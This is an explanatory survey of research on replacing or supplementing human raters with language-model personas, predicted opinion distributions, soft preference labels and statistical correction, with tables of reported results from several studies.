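A simulated crowd can match people in a group's average answer, in the spread of answers within the group, or in each individual's answer. The table uses the two groups described above, in which 45% and 75% of people call a comment toxic. The last column shows how often a persona's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person from the same group.

| Crowd | First group | Second group | Everyone | Matches an individual |
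|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Every persona gives the overall majority's answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Each persona gives its group's most common answer | 0% | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Personas answer at their group's actual rates | 45% | 75% | 60% | 57% |

As with single labelers, the crowd that reproduces every distribution is the worst at predicting individuals. The crowd that predicts individuals best makes each group unanimous, so group membership explains all the variation instead of 9%. This crowd would look fairly accurate to a developer who checked only the overall share, at 50% compared with 60%.

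*When Synthetic Users Fail* found a milder version of this pattern. It gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of respondents to two surveys: the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. These are extreme cases. Across questions and groups, the models' figures were typically about 3 to 14 percentage points higher than the human ones, except for one small model that mostly failed to give valid answers.

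Exaggerated differences could mislead a developer who wants to know which groups disagree about a safety rule. When compared with the real data, the models in the benchmark picked the wrong group as the most extreme on a question in 50% to 72% of cases. On the World Values Survey, in up to 41% of cases, they also produced large gaps where people showed almost none.

The models predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the US survey, the best model and the table were both right 58.9% of the time, while a simple regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models were right 17% to 28% of the time and the table about 39%. The table had one advantage, since it was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions, which a developer who replaces raters with personas doesn't have.

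Personas also agree with each other too much when they label text. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that keep every rater's labels. In one, six people labeled tweets about Brexit. Three were Muslims or immigrants, and three were researchers with a Western background. In the other, eight experts in gender studies labeled abuse in conversations with chatbots. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B a persona based on the published description of each rater.

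Without random sampling, Krippendorff's alpha among the personas was 0.81 on the tweets and 0.91 on the conversations, compared with 0.35 and 0.65 among people. A temperature of 0.8 lowered the personas' alpha to 0.58 on the tweets and 0.60 on the conversations. The alpha on the conversations is then slightly below the human one, but random sampling adds variation unrelated to the persona.

The personas did not correspond to the people they were based on, either. In the conversations, seven of the eight experts labeled most like one persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and the eighth labeled most like another persona who was also a white British woman. The other six personas matched none of the experts. On the tweets, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant came closest to two raters in the Western group. The model is small and old. One published prompt also asked about hate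 toward Brexit, while the human raters had labeled hate speech in general, so the mismatch on the tweets may partly reflect a different question.

### Misportrayed and flattened groups

Models may also learn about a group mainly from what outsiders write about it. Online text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability, so when a text mentions blind people, for example, the writer may well be sighted. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether personas resemble the group itself or outsiders imitating it.

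Researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States for a study of 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered as people with the same identities. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote in one answer that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, although such a person's opinions on immigration need not concern eyesight.

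The researchers used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, which gives 24 comparisons per identity. When asked what life is like for someone with that identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people, and 23 for white people. The number for white people is perhaps so high because they seldom mention their race when they write.

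They found no such effect on labeling tasks, including toxicity, because people and models gave similar answers whatever the identity. This is reassuring for short labels, but the labeling tests covered only race and gender, not disability or age. Misportrayal is more likely to matter when a model has to explain a persona's judgment or describe what the persona would want from a chatbot.

The same study found that models flatten groups, meaning that their answers vary less within a group than people's do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* uses "flattening" to mean the loss of differences between groups, and presents its results as the opposite. The two findings are compatible, and the third crowd in the table has both problems, with no variation within groups and too much between them.

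Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model trained only to imitate text can still reproduce a mix of answers, and all four models had been tuned further. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to what group members had written, but neither change solved the problem completely.

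### When a model estimates a group better than people do

The best evidence in favor of models comes from a different use of group descriptions. Instead of playing one member of a group, the model estimates what percentage of the group would call a comment toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, analyze when such an estimate is more accurate than human labels. If k estimates are averaged, the expected squared error is

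μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here μ is the bias (how far off the estimates are on average), V is the variance of single estimates around their average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Adding estimates reduces only the last term.

A model that gives a consistent but clearly biased estimate of a group's opinion can be more accurate than a small random sample of the group. One randomly chosen member's opinion is an unbiased estimate, but it has high variance. If 60% of the group would call a comment toxic, one member's label has an expected squared error of 0.24, and the average of k members' labels has an expected squared error of 0.24/k. A model that always estimates 75% has a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225, which is lower than the expected error for ten members (0.024) but higher than for eleven (0.022).

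Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 comments for which at least 50 members of each target group had given their opinions. A single model estimate of women's opinion was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Most datasets have no more ratings than that per item, and not all of them come from one group. By this measure, a model's estimate of a group's view of a single comment is at least as accurate as one drawn from an ordinary dataset.

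Three to five labels is still a low standard, because on a comment that splits a group 60/40, an estimate from that many labels is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 similar comments would mostly cancel the sampling errors of human raters, but not a bias that the model repeats on every comment.

Models also estimated the group's opinion more accurately than people did, even people who belonged to the group. People usually guessed too low, and women were especially inaccurate about men. Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders picture the wrong members of the group and project their own standards onto them, and that both errors push the estimate in the same direction. If each error is 10 points (0.1), their combined squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, twice what they would contribute separately (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02). The experiment measured only the total error, so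 its results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

The advantage depends on the group. On DICES, the error of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose as the target group became narrower, for example from a whole race to one gender within it. Part of that rise is probably an artifact, because the smallest groups in DICES-350 have only a few raters, which makes their real opinion uncertain. The model was also generally less accurate for less common racial groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters. Small sample size explains less of that gap, since DICES-350 has similar numbers of each.

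Human estimators were significantly better than most models at one task central to rater disagreement, identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A model can estimate both groups' averages fairly well and still miss the difference between them. Explicit reasoning often made the models' estimates worse, because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinions. Ni and colleagues had noticed the same behavior in DeepSeek-R1.

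For a yes-or-no label, a group's average also determines its spread, since 60% "yes" means 40% "no". This isn't true on a five-point scale, where a group that unanimously answers 3 has the same average as one that splits evenly between 1 and 5. An accurate estimate of the average can therefore fail to show which items divide raters most.

### Personas built from a person's own answers

Demographic labels describe a person in little detail. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) instead gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to complete another as that person. They had data from 2,058 people on 15 questionnaires.

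On a six-item scale about always seeking the best option, Llama 3.1 70B without a persona chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never chose two of the five possible answers. The average entropy of its answers was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. Adding different people's answers to a personality questionnaire to the prompts raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, closing about 80% of the gap. Raising the temperature never produced a comparable improvement. The comparison was with a model that had no persona, so it doesn't show how much better questionnaire answers are than demographic traits.

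The simulated answers also kept some of the structure of human ones. Lee and Wang compared how strongly the scores in each of 139 pairs of questionnaires were related in people and in the simulation. Across these pairs, the human and simulated relationships had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 for the three models. The models usually got the direction of a relationship right but often got its strength wrong.

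The personas restored the spread of scores but predicted individual people's scores only weakly. Across the pairs, the average correlation between a simulated person's score and the real person's score was 0.15 to 0.21, so one questionnaire accounted for at most about 4% of the variance. With answers to 14 questionnaires, which Lee and Wang tried only on Llama 3.1 70B, the average correlation rose to 0.42, or about 18% of the variance. The correlation was highest for conscientiousness.

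These tests used personality and attitude scales, so the results may not carry over to toxicity or preference labels. The method also requires real people to fill in long questionnaires. A developer could ask the same people to label some of the items, then use those labels to check and correct the labels from their personas.

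## Asking for or training on the whole distribution of answers

A simulated crowd needs a separate answer from every persona. A developer who only wants to know how people would divide can ask the model for the percentages instead. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model:

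- Read the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter as its next token.
- Have the model write 30 answers in a row, such as "ABBBAAB...", and count them.
- Have the model write down the percentages, which gives a verbalized distribution.

The models first received a description of a biased coin, including its probability of heads. Their token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated ones, but the sequences and percentages they wrote were close.

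In the main test, the models estimated how groups such as Republicans or women had answered 100 questions from OpinionQA, and how people in different countries had answered 100 from GlobalOpinionQA. In a third dataset, 346 people had said how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' estimates and the real answers.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 written answers | Written percentages |
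|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The token probabilities did worse than an even spread over the options, which would score 0.363. Raising the temperature lowered GPT-4's score to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469.

The written percentages were the most accurate for every model, but they were still not very accurate. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 random draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an error of 0.226 is what about eight randomly chosen members of the group would give (30 × (0.115/0.226)² ≈ 8). On two of the datasets, they also asked people to guess the groups' answers. People's guesses were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4's percentages by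 0.204. Meister and colleagues consider human guesses a low standard, because people are known to guess badly about their political opponents.

### Told to answer A 70% of the time

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied why separate answers are so much worse than written estimates. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect the output. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, it correctly wrote 70% and 30%.

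A higher temperature doesn't help because the model's token probabilities are too lopsided. The log odds of A over B were 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1, while a 70/30 split has log odds of 0.85. Producing that split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues also told the model to sample its answer by writing a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

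Across five artificial distributions, eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time produced average distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Asking for a list of 20 answers or for percentages reduced the distance to 0.03. This improvement is less impressive because the prompt already contained the percentages and the model could copy them. In a list, the model can also arrange the answers to match the percentages, which it can't do when giving a single answer. The lists were not random draws. Repeated lists had nearly the same order, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails.

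### The survey test

Survey questions are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain the result. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answers from OpinionQA and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew survey results. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). When GPT-4o was instead asked once for the public's distribution, with no personas, the distance was 0.22.

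They then called the model 50 times for each of 100 persona–question pairs (20 questions for each of five personas). In 57% of the pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80% it gave one answer in more than 90% of the calls. Each persona stands for everyone who shares its six traits, and those people disagree with each other, so its answers should vary more than those of one person with a settled opinion.

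Jang and colleagues checked whether the written estimates did better only because the model had good information about most of the questions. On the 25 questions where the written estimates were worst, they were still closer to the Pew results than the personas were, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

A developer who needs separate labels could therefore ask the model for percentages and have an ordinary program draw labels from them. This would reproduce the estimated split on each item, but it would lose patterns across items, such as a strict human rater's tendency to be strict on every item, because the program would draw the labels for each item independently.

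### Base models, tuned models and stages of training

Jang and colleagues compared three small tuned models with their base models on five artificial distributions to find the source of the problem. The table gives the average distance when the models produced one answer at a time.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

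All three base models also did badly on the two uneven five-way distributions. Llama was an exception among the tuned models, coming within 0.02 of the 70/30 target. Mistral's published description mentions supervised tuning but no RLHF, so the effect apparently does not require reward training.

The distance increased at every stage of OLMo-2's training, from 0.236 for the 7-billion-parameter base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference training, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the previous one, so these figures don't show what any stage would do by itself. More training does not necessarily produce a large distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B on trillions of tokens that were not instructions, had a distance of only 0.168.

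The base models in the table saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw none, which could account for some of the gap. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment that used the same prompt throughout. They calculated how tuning had changed Qwen2.5's weights, then added different amounts of that change to the base model. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the change.

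They repeated the artificial tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The distance exceeded 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target with single answers, but was never above 0.05 with lists of 20. The severity varied a lot between models. On the 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the more likely answer in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave it in 77%.

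Jang and colleagues did not run the survey test on these five models. They repeated it only on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where written estimates reduced the distance from 0.44–0.53 to 0.24–0.29. The exact survey figures therefore apply to GPT-4o and may differ for current models, although GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave answers that did not vary in one of the behavioral experiments described earlier.

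### Varying the wording and the order of the options

Some simulations need an answer from each persona, so Jang and colleagues looked for a way to make those answers vary. For each call, they randomly chose one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls.

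In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing only the order produced 60% of the improvement, and changing only the phrasing produced 56%. Changing the spacing, punctuation and opening of the prompt produced 13%, and using a temperature of 1.5 produced a similarly small improvement.

Almost any added variation will help when the answers barely vary, so the improvement doesn't prove that the new answers resemble real disagreement. There is some evidence that they do. On two small Qwen models, the pooled answers moved closer to the model's own written estimate than to an even spread. GPT-4o also got the direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans right on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16, though that is a gain of only three questions.

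The cause of the variation is also a concern, because a persona that changes its answer when the options are swapped is showing the same order bias that Google's researchers tried to cancel in their AI labels. The method uses this bias to make up for missing disagreement, and its result is still much worse than a single written estimate of the distribution.

### Training a model on survey distributions

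Prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on how real groups had split in their survey answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys that are not in OpinionQA, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, religion or income. It has another 133 questions from the General Social Survey for testing whether the training carries over to a different pollster. In total, SubPOP has about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a group and the distribution of its answers to a question.

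Each prompt names a group, such as people who live in the South, and asks a survey question. The researchers read the model's probability for each answer letter and compare it with the group's actual share, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ P<sub>people</sub>(answer) × ln [P<sub>people</sub>(answer) / P<sub>model</sub>(answer)]

If a group splits 60/40, a model that predicts the same 60/40 split has a loss of 0. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.05), or 0.56, mostly from giving the minority's answer too little probability. Training on only the most popular answer instead gives the overconfident model the lower loss, as it does with reward models.

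The table shows the results for the Llama-2-7B base model as Wasserstein distances, the measure used for OpinionQA. Lower is better.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| No extra training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Trained on the most popular answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Trained on the full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| A resample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

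Training on the most popular answer helped only a little, although it used the same questions and groups. Training on 100 copies of each question, with the answers in the same proportions as people's, worked almost as well as training on the full distribution (0.107 on OpinionQA).

Suh and colleagues then trained the chat version of the same model, which had already been through RLHF. Without extra training, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.308, far worse than an even spread, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After training on the full distributions, its distance was 0.109, nearly as low as the base model's 0.106. The gap was larger on the General Social Survey, where the chat model's distance after training was 0.148 and the base model's was 0.121.

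The recovery shows that RLHF doesn't permanently prevent a model from giving spread-out answers. But the model may not have kept its earlier information about people's opinions, since it could have learned that information again from the training data.

The gains also extended to groups outside the training data. For four age groups, training closed 38% to 55% of the gap between the untrained model and the human resample. The gains were smaller for some other groups, such as Orthodox Christians (30%). All the surveys were from the United States and none asked about chatbot answers, so a developer would need similar data on preferences to use this method for labeling. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to AI judges, training them to match both the distribution of human evaluations and a single label.

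Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, leave the model unchanged. They create many simulated respondents with varied attitudes, record their answers, and weight the respondents so that their combined answers match the real shares on some of a survey's questions as closely as possible. They then use the same weights to predict answers to the remaining questions. Each respondent can always give the same answer, because the spread comes from differences between respondents. The method was competitive with a model trained on survey data while using less than 3% as much of that data.

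### Three uses for a predicted split in preference training

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. A developer could use the 60% as a soft label, set a smaller reward gap for the pair, or flag the pair for human review.

With an ordinary reward model, the first two uses are equivalent, since a 60% label produces the reward gap of 0.41 calculated earlier. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on soft labels from real split votes, including those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels in general, on the grounds that the observed split estimates people's judgments better than any single vote does.

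Soft labels can also train a chatbot directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot's own probabilities until they imply the right preferences. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares ways of adding soft labels to DPO. For a 60% label, the table shows how strongly three versions push the chatbot toward A, depending on the preference for A that its probabilities currently imply. A negative number is a push toward B.

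| Method | Implied preference 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (treats A as the winner) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Conservative DPO treats a 60/40 split as a target, so it stops raising the model's preference for the majority answer at 60% and corrects any overshoot. Geometric DPO, the version the paper proposes, multiplies the push by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. An evenly split pair then has no effect, and a 60/40 pair pushes weakly toward the majority answer, even past 60%.

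The geometric version did better on standard benchmarks, especially when many labels indicated only moderate confidence. This is unsurprising, because these benchmarks score a chatbot on whether it gives the better answer, not on how closely it matches a split in preferences. The labels came from Google's PaLM 2 model rather than from people's votes, so the experiment tests soft labels but not human disagreement.

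Even the conservative version doesn't make the chatbot write A 60% of the time. The 60% is the preference implied by how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. DPO, like RLHF, divides the log odds of that preference by β, so with a small β the chatbot's answers may still be nearly unanimous.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI judge: averaging repeated verdicts, asking for a number, and reading token probabilities. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that repeated verdicts will often be identical. All three methods also measure the judge's own opinion unless the prompt asks about people's opinions.

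The third use, flagging, keeps people involved. In HelpSteer2, the first three ratings determined whether more were collected, whereas a predicted split could select pairs before anyone had rated them. The best detector in *Diverging Preferences* had an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, where about 24% of pairs divide raters. If its scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between their peaks would flag about 445 of every 1,000 pairs. Around 145 of those would be divided, compared with 107 in a random selection of the same size, and the flag would miss another 95 divided pairs.

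The evidence for these uses differs:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Soft labels from human votes | Tested in reward-model training |
| Soft labels from an AI labeler's own probabilities | Tested in Constitutional AI, RLAIF and DPO |
| Soft labels from a forecast of how people would split | Proposal |
| Flagging pairs by their predicted split | Detection tested, effect on training not tested |

Jang and colleagues also propose rewarding the labeling model for a whole group of answers, because if each answer is rewarded separately, the model does best by repeating the highest-scoring one. They suggest testing models on repeated calls, since a single call can't reveal this problem. They did not try either proposal in training.

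### Checking an estimate for a new question

These studies could measure the distance between model and human answers only because researchers had already asked people the same questions. A developer who uses a model to avoid collecting human labels has no human answers to compare a new estimate with. If the model writes "60% prefer A", the true share could be 40% or 80%, and the developer can't tell from the output. Asking again with different wording shows whether the model's estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

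Good results on old questions are some reassurance if the new questions are similar. Pham, Qu and colleagues report in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that models' predicted distributions become less accurate when the culture or subject changes, and that distributions the models write out directly are often miscalibrated. Preferences between two chatbot answers are a different subject from most opinion polls, so accuracy on polls may not carry over to them.

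Human data can correct some of this error. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, learned a rule that adjusts the percentage a model assigns to an answer to make it more realistic. The rule might, for example, lower every estimate of 60% to 45%. These corrections raised agreement with survey results by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. Between one and ten human distributions were enough to learn a useful rule. For the five main models, agreement rose by only about 5 points when the models wrote out percentages, but by about 20 when the distributions were built from repeated single answers. Agreement fell for some demographic groups.

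This kind of correction can raise the average score without improving the model's information about any question. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had exactly the same score, 80.3, after correction. That would happen if the correction had flattened every prediction into an even spread. The researchers also held out only a tenth of that survey's 40 questions for the test, or about four.

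Asking even a few people can expose a large error in a model's prediction. If a model predicts that 90% of people would call an answer safe but the true share is 60%, the votes of ten raters would usually fit 60% better than 90%, according to the earlier calculation for 60/40 and 90/10 items.

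## Keeping a smaller number of human raters

A developer can have an AI label every item, collect human labels for a small sample, and use the differences between the two to correct the AI's overall results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) adapts this idea to questions that have no single correct answer and that different groups of people answer differently. Its method, perspective-driven inference (PDI), estimates a separate average for each group, such as the average offensiveness rating that raters over 50 would give a set of comments.

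### Correcting the AI's labels for each group

The estimate for a group is the AI's average label over all items, plus the average difference (human label minus AI label) on the items that people also labeled.

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI labels 1,000 comments and calls 20% of them offensive. Raters over 50 label a random 50 of these comments and call 18 offensive (36%), while the AI calls 12 of the same 50 offensive (24%). The AI is 12 points too low for this group, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 12 points, or 32%. Raters under 35 label another 50 and call 10 offensive where the AI calls 9 offensive, so their estimate is 22%. The AI's labels alone would give 20% for both groups and hide a 10-point difference.

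The corrected 32% is a better estimate than the older raters' 36%, because the AI's labels suggest that the sample they rated had a higher share of offensive comments than the full set. If the AI and the older raters disagree on six of the 50 comments, the standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the AI would take about 109 human labels. When the AI's labels predict the raters' answers less well, the method gives them less weight and the benefit shrinks.

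PDI also chooses which raters to ask:

1. The AI labels every item.
2. The researchers collect the first half of the human labels at random.
3. A small model learns to predict the AI's squared error from a rater's demographic traits.
4. In three further batches, the researchers collect more labels from the groups with the largest predicted errors.
5. The correction weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. A label with a 10% chance counts as ten labels, and one with a 40% chance counts as 2.5.

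Mehrotra and colleagues tested PDI on 1,000 politeness ratings of emails and 1,000 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. They treated the group averages in the full data as the truth and gave the correction methods 200 human labels per trial. The table shows the average error for offensiveness, in percentage points, over 20 trials with GPT-5.2 as the AI labeler. The last column shows how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

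| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50+ | Average | Interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 20.1 | 12% |
| AI with a few labeled examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 53% |
| AI with personas | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 | 13% |
| Correction, raters chosen at random | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 95% |
| PDI | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 95% |

Most of the reduction in error came from the human labels. Choosing raters by predicted error lowered the error for people over 50 only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, and tripled it for the youngest group. PDI collected 85 labels from the youngest group, nearly as many as the 87 from random selection, so the extra error probably comes from the unequal weights. On politeness, PDI lowered the error for people over 50 from 13.6 to 11.2 points but raised the average error from 6.4 to 7.1. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore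 recommend PDI for improving estimates of badly modeled groups, not for getting the best average result.

A large squared error also doesn't always mean that a group needs more labels. If the AI rates every comment exactly one point too low for a group, a few labels are enough to correct it. Extra labels help most where the AI's error varies from item to item.

PDI helps only if the AI is more wrong about some groups than others. In three further datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant differences in error between groups after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest checking for such differences with the first random labels before deciding whether to use PDI.

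Persona prompting was unreliable. On offensiveness, six of eight models had a larger average error with personas than without. For Claude Haiku 4.5, personas raised the error from 28.9 to 48.4 points, while a few labeled examples lowered it to 5.3. Personas did better on politeness, where they gave three of the eight models their lowest error.

PDI preserves differences between groups across a whole dataset, but not the spread of answers on each item. A developer who wants to know which comments older raters disagree about still needs about 20 of those raters per comment to tell a 60/40 split from a 90/10 one.

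### Raters who see the AI's label first

A cheaper way to involve people is to have them review the AI's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers to test how this affects the labels.

The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters could apply any of 20 labels to a quote, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each quote in each of four conditions, and nobody took part in more than one condition:

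- Raters saw no suggestions.
- They saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4 below the quote.
- They saw the same list with a note that it came from AI.
- They saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form.

The table compares the first condition with the other three. The F1 score measures how closely GPT-4's labels match the majority's, and the score with suggestions comes from the second condition.

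| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that most raters also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Schroeder and colleagues had expected suggestions to save time, but raters who saw them took longer, possibly because they were also asked how helpful the suggestions were. These raters reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, although they failed the attention checks about as often as the others.

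The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Without them, the majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes. With the listed suggestions, the majority applied it to 19, which made this reason for a health decision appear as common as wanting to get back to normal.

GPT-4's F1 score rose although its labels stayed the same, because those labels had influenced the standard used to judge them. The same happened with Llama 3.1 70B, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters had seen its suggestions.

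Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a rater can easily overlook one of 20 labels and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no expert labels to show how often this happened. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do. Even if both are true, the assisted labels are not independent evidence of what people think.

Suppose that 60% of people would call an answer unsafe if they judged it alone, and that half of those who disagree with an AI's suggestion accept it anyway. If the AI suggests "unsafe", 80% of raters will choose "unsafe", but if it suggests "safe", only 30% will. A developer who sees an 80/20 split can't tell whether opinion was 60/40 and half the dissenters accepted the suggestion, or whether opinion was already 80/20. Adding raters doesn't help, because the suggestion pushes all of them in the same direction.

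Raters therefore need to record their own answers before they see the AI's. The developer can then show them the AI's label and store any second answer separately, which preserves the original spread of answers and still lets raters correct mistakes.

Methods such as PDI depend on this order too. In the invented example, the older raters disagreed with the AI on six of 50 comments. If three of those raters had accepted the AI's label, the measured error would have been 6 points instead of 12, and the corrected estimate would have been 26% instead of 32%.

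### The alternative annotator test

Developers also need a way to decide when an AI can take over from human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test in which at least three people and the AI label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the AI each match the remaining raters.

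Suppose raters A and B call an answer unsafe, rater C calls it safe, and the AI calls it unsafe. When the AI and C are each compared with A and B, the AI matches both and C matches neither, so the AI wins this item. A tie counts for both the AI and C. Suppose that over 100 items the AI does at least as well as C on 80, and C does at least as well as the AI on 85. The AI is then 5 percentage points behind.

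The test allows the AI to be slightly worse because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 points when the raters are crowdworkers, 15 for trained workers and 20 for experts. The AI counts as beating a rater if a significance test shows it is behind by less than the margin, and it passes if it beats at least half the raters. In the example, the result would be good enough with a 20-point margin but too uncertain with a 10-point margin.

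On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that an AI gets the highest possible score for matching the raters if it always gives the majority's label, so it can do perfectly on this test and still lose every minority answer. For subjective tasks, they propose a version of the test that gives minority votes more weight.

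### AltRA-Test

Many datasets can't meet the requirement that the same people label the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published an extension in November 2026 that needs at least three human labels per item but not the raters' identities. For each item, the test draws three human labels, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The AI can pass even if agreement falls, as long as the loss is smaller than

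allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The researchers repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the items. The AI passes if the loss is within the limit in at least about 95% of the resamples.

The test works well when each item has a correct answer. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 98% of AI labelers that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On an image dataset with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average rater, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

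Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when they used step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The result depended heavily on the task. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on rating how persuasive arguments were.

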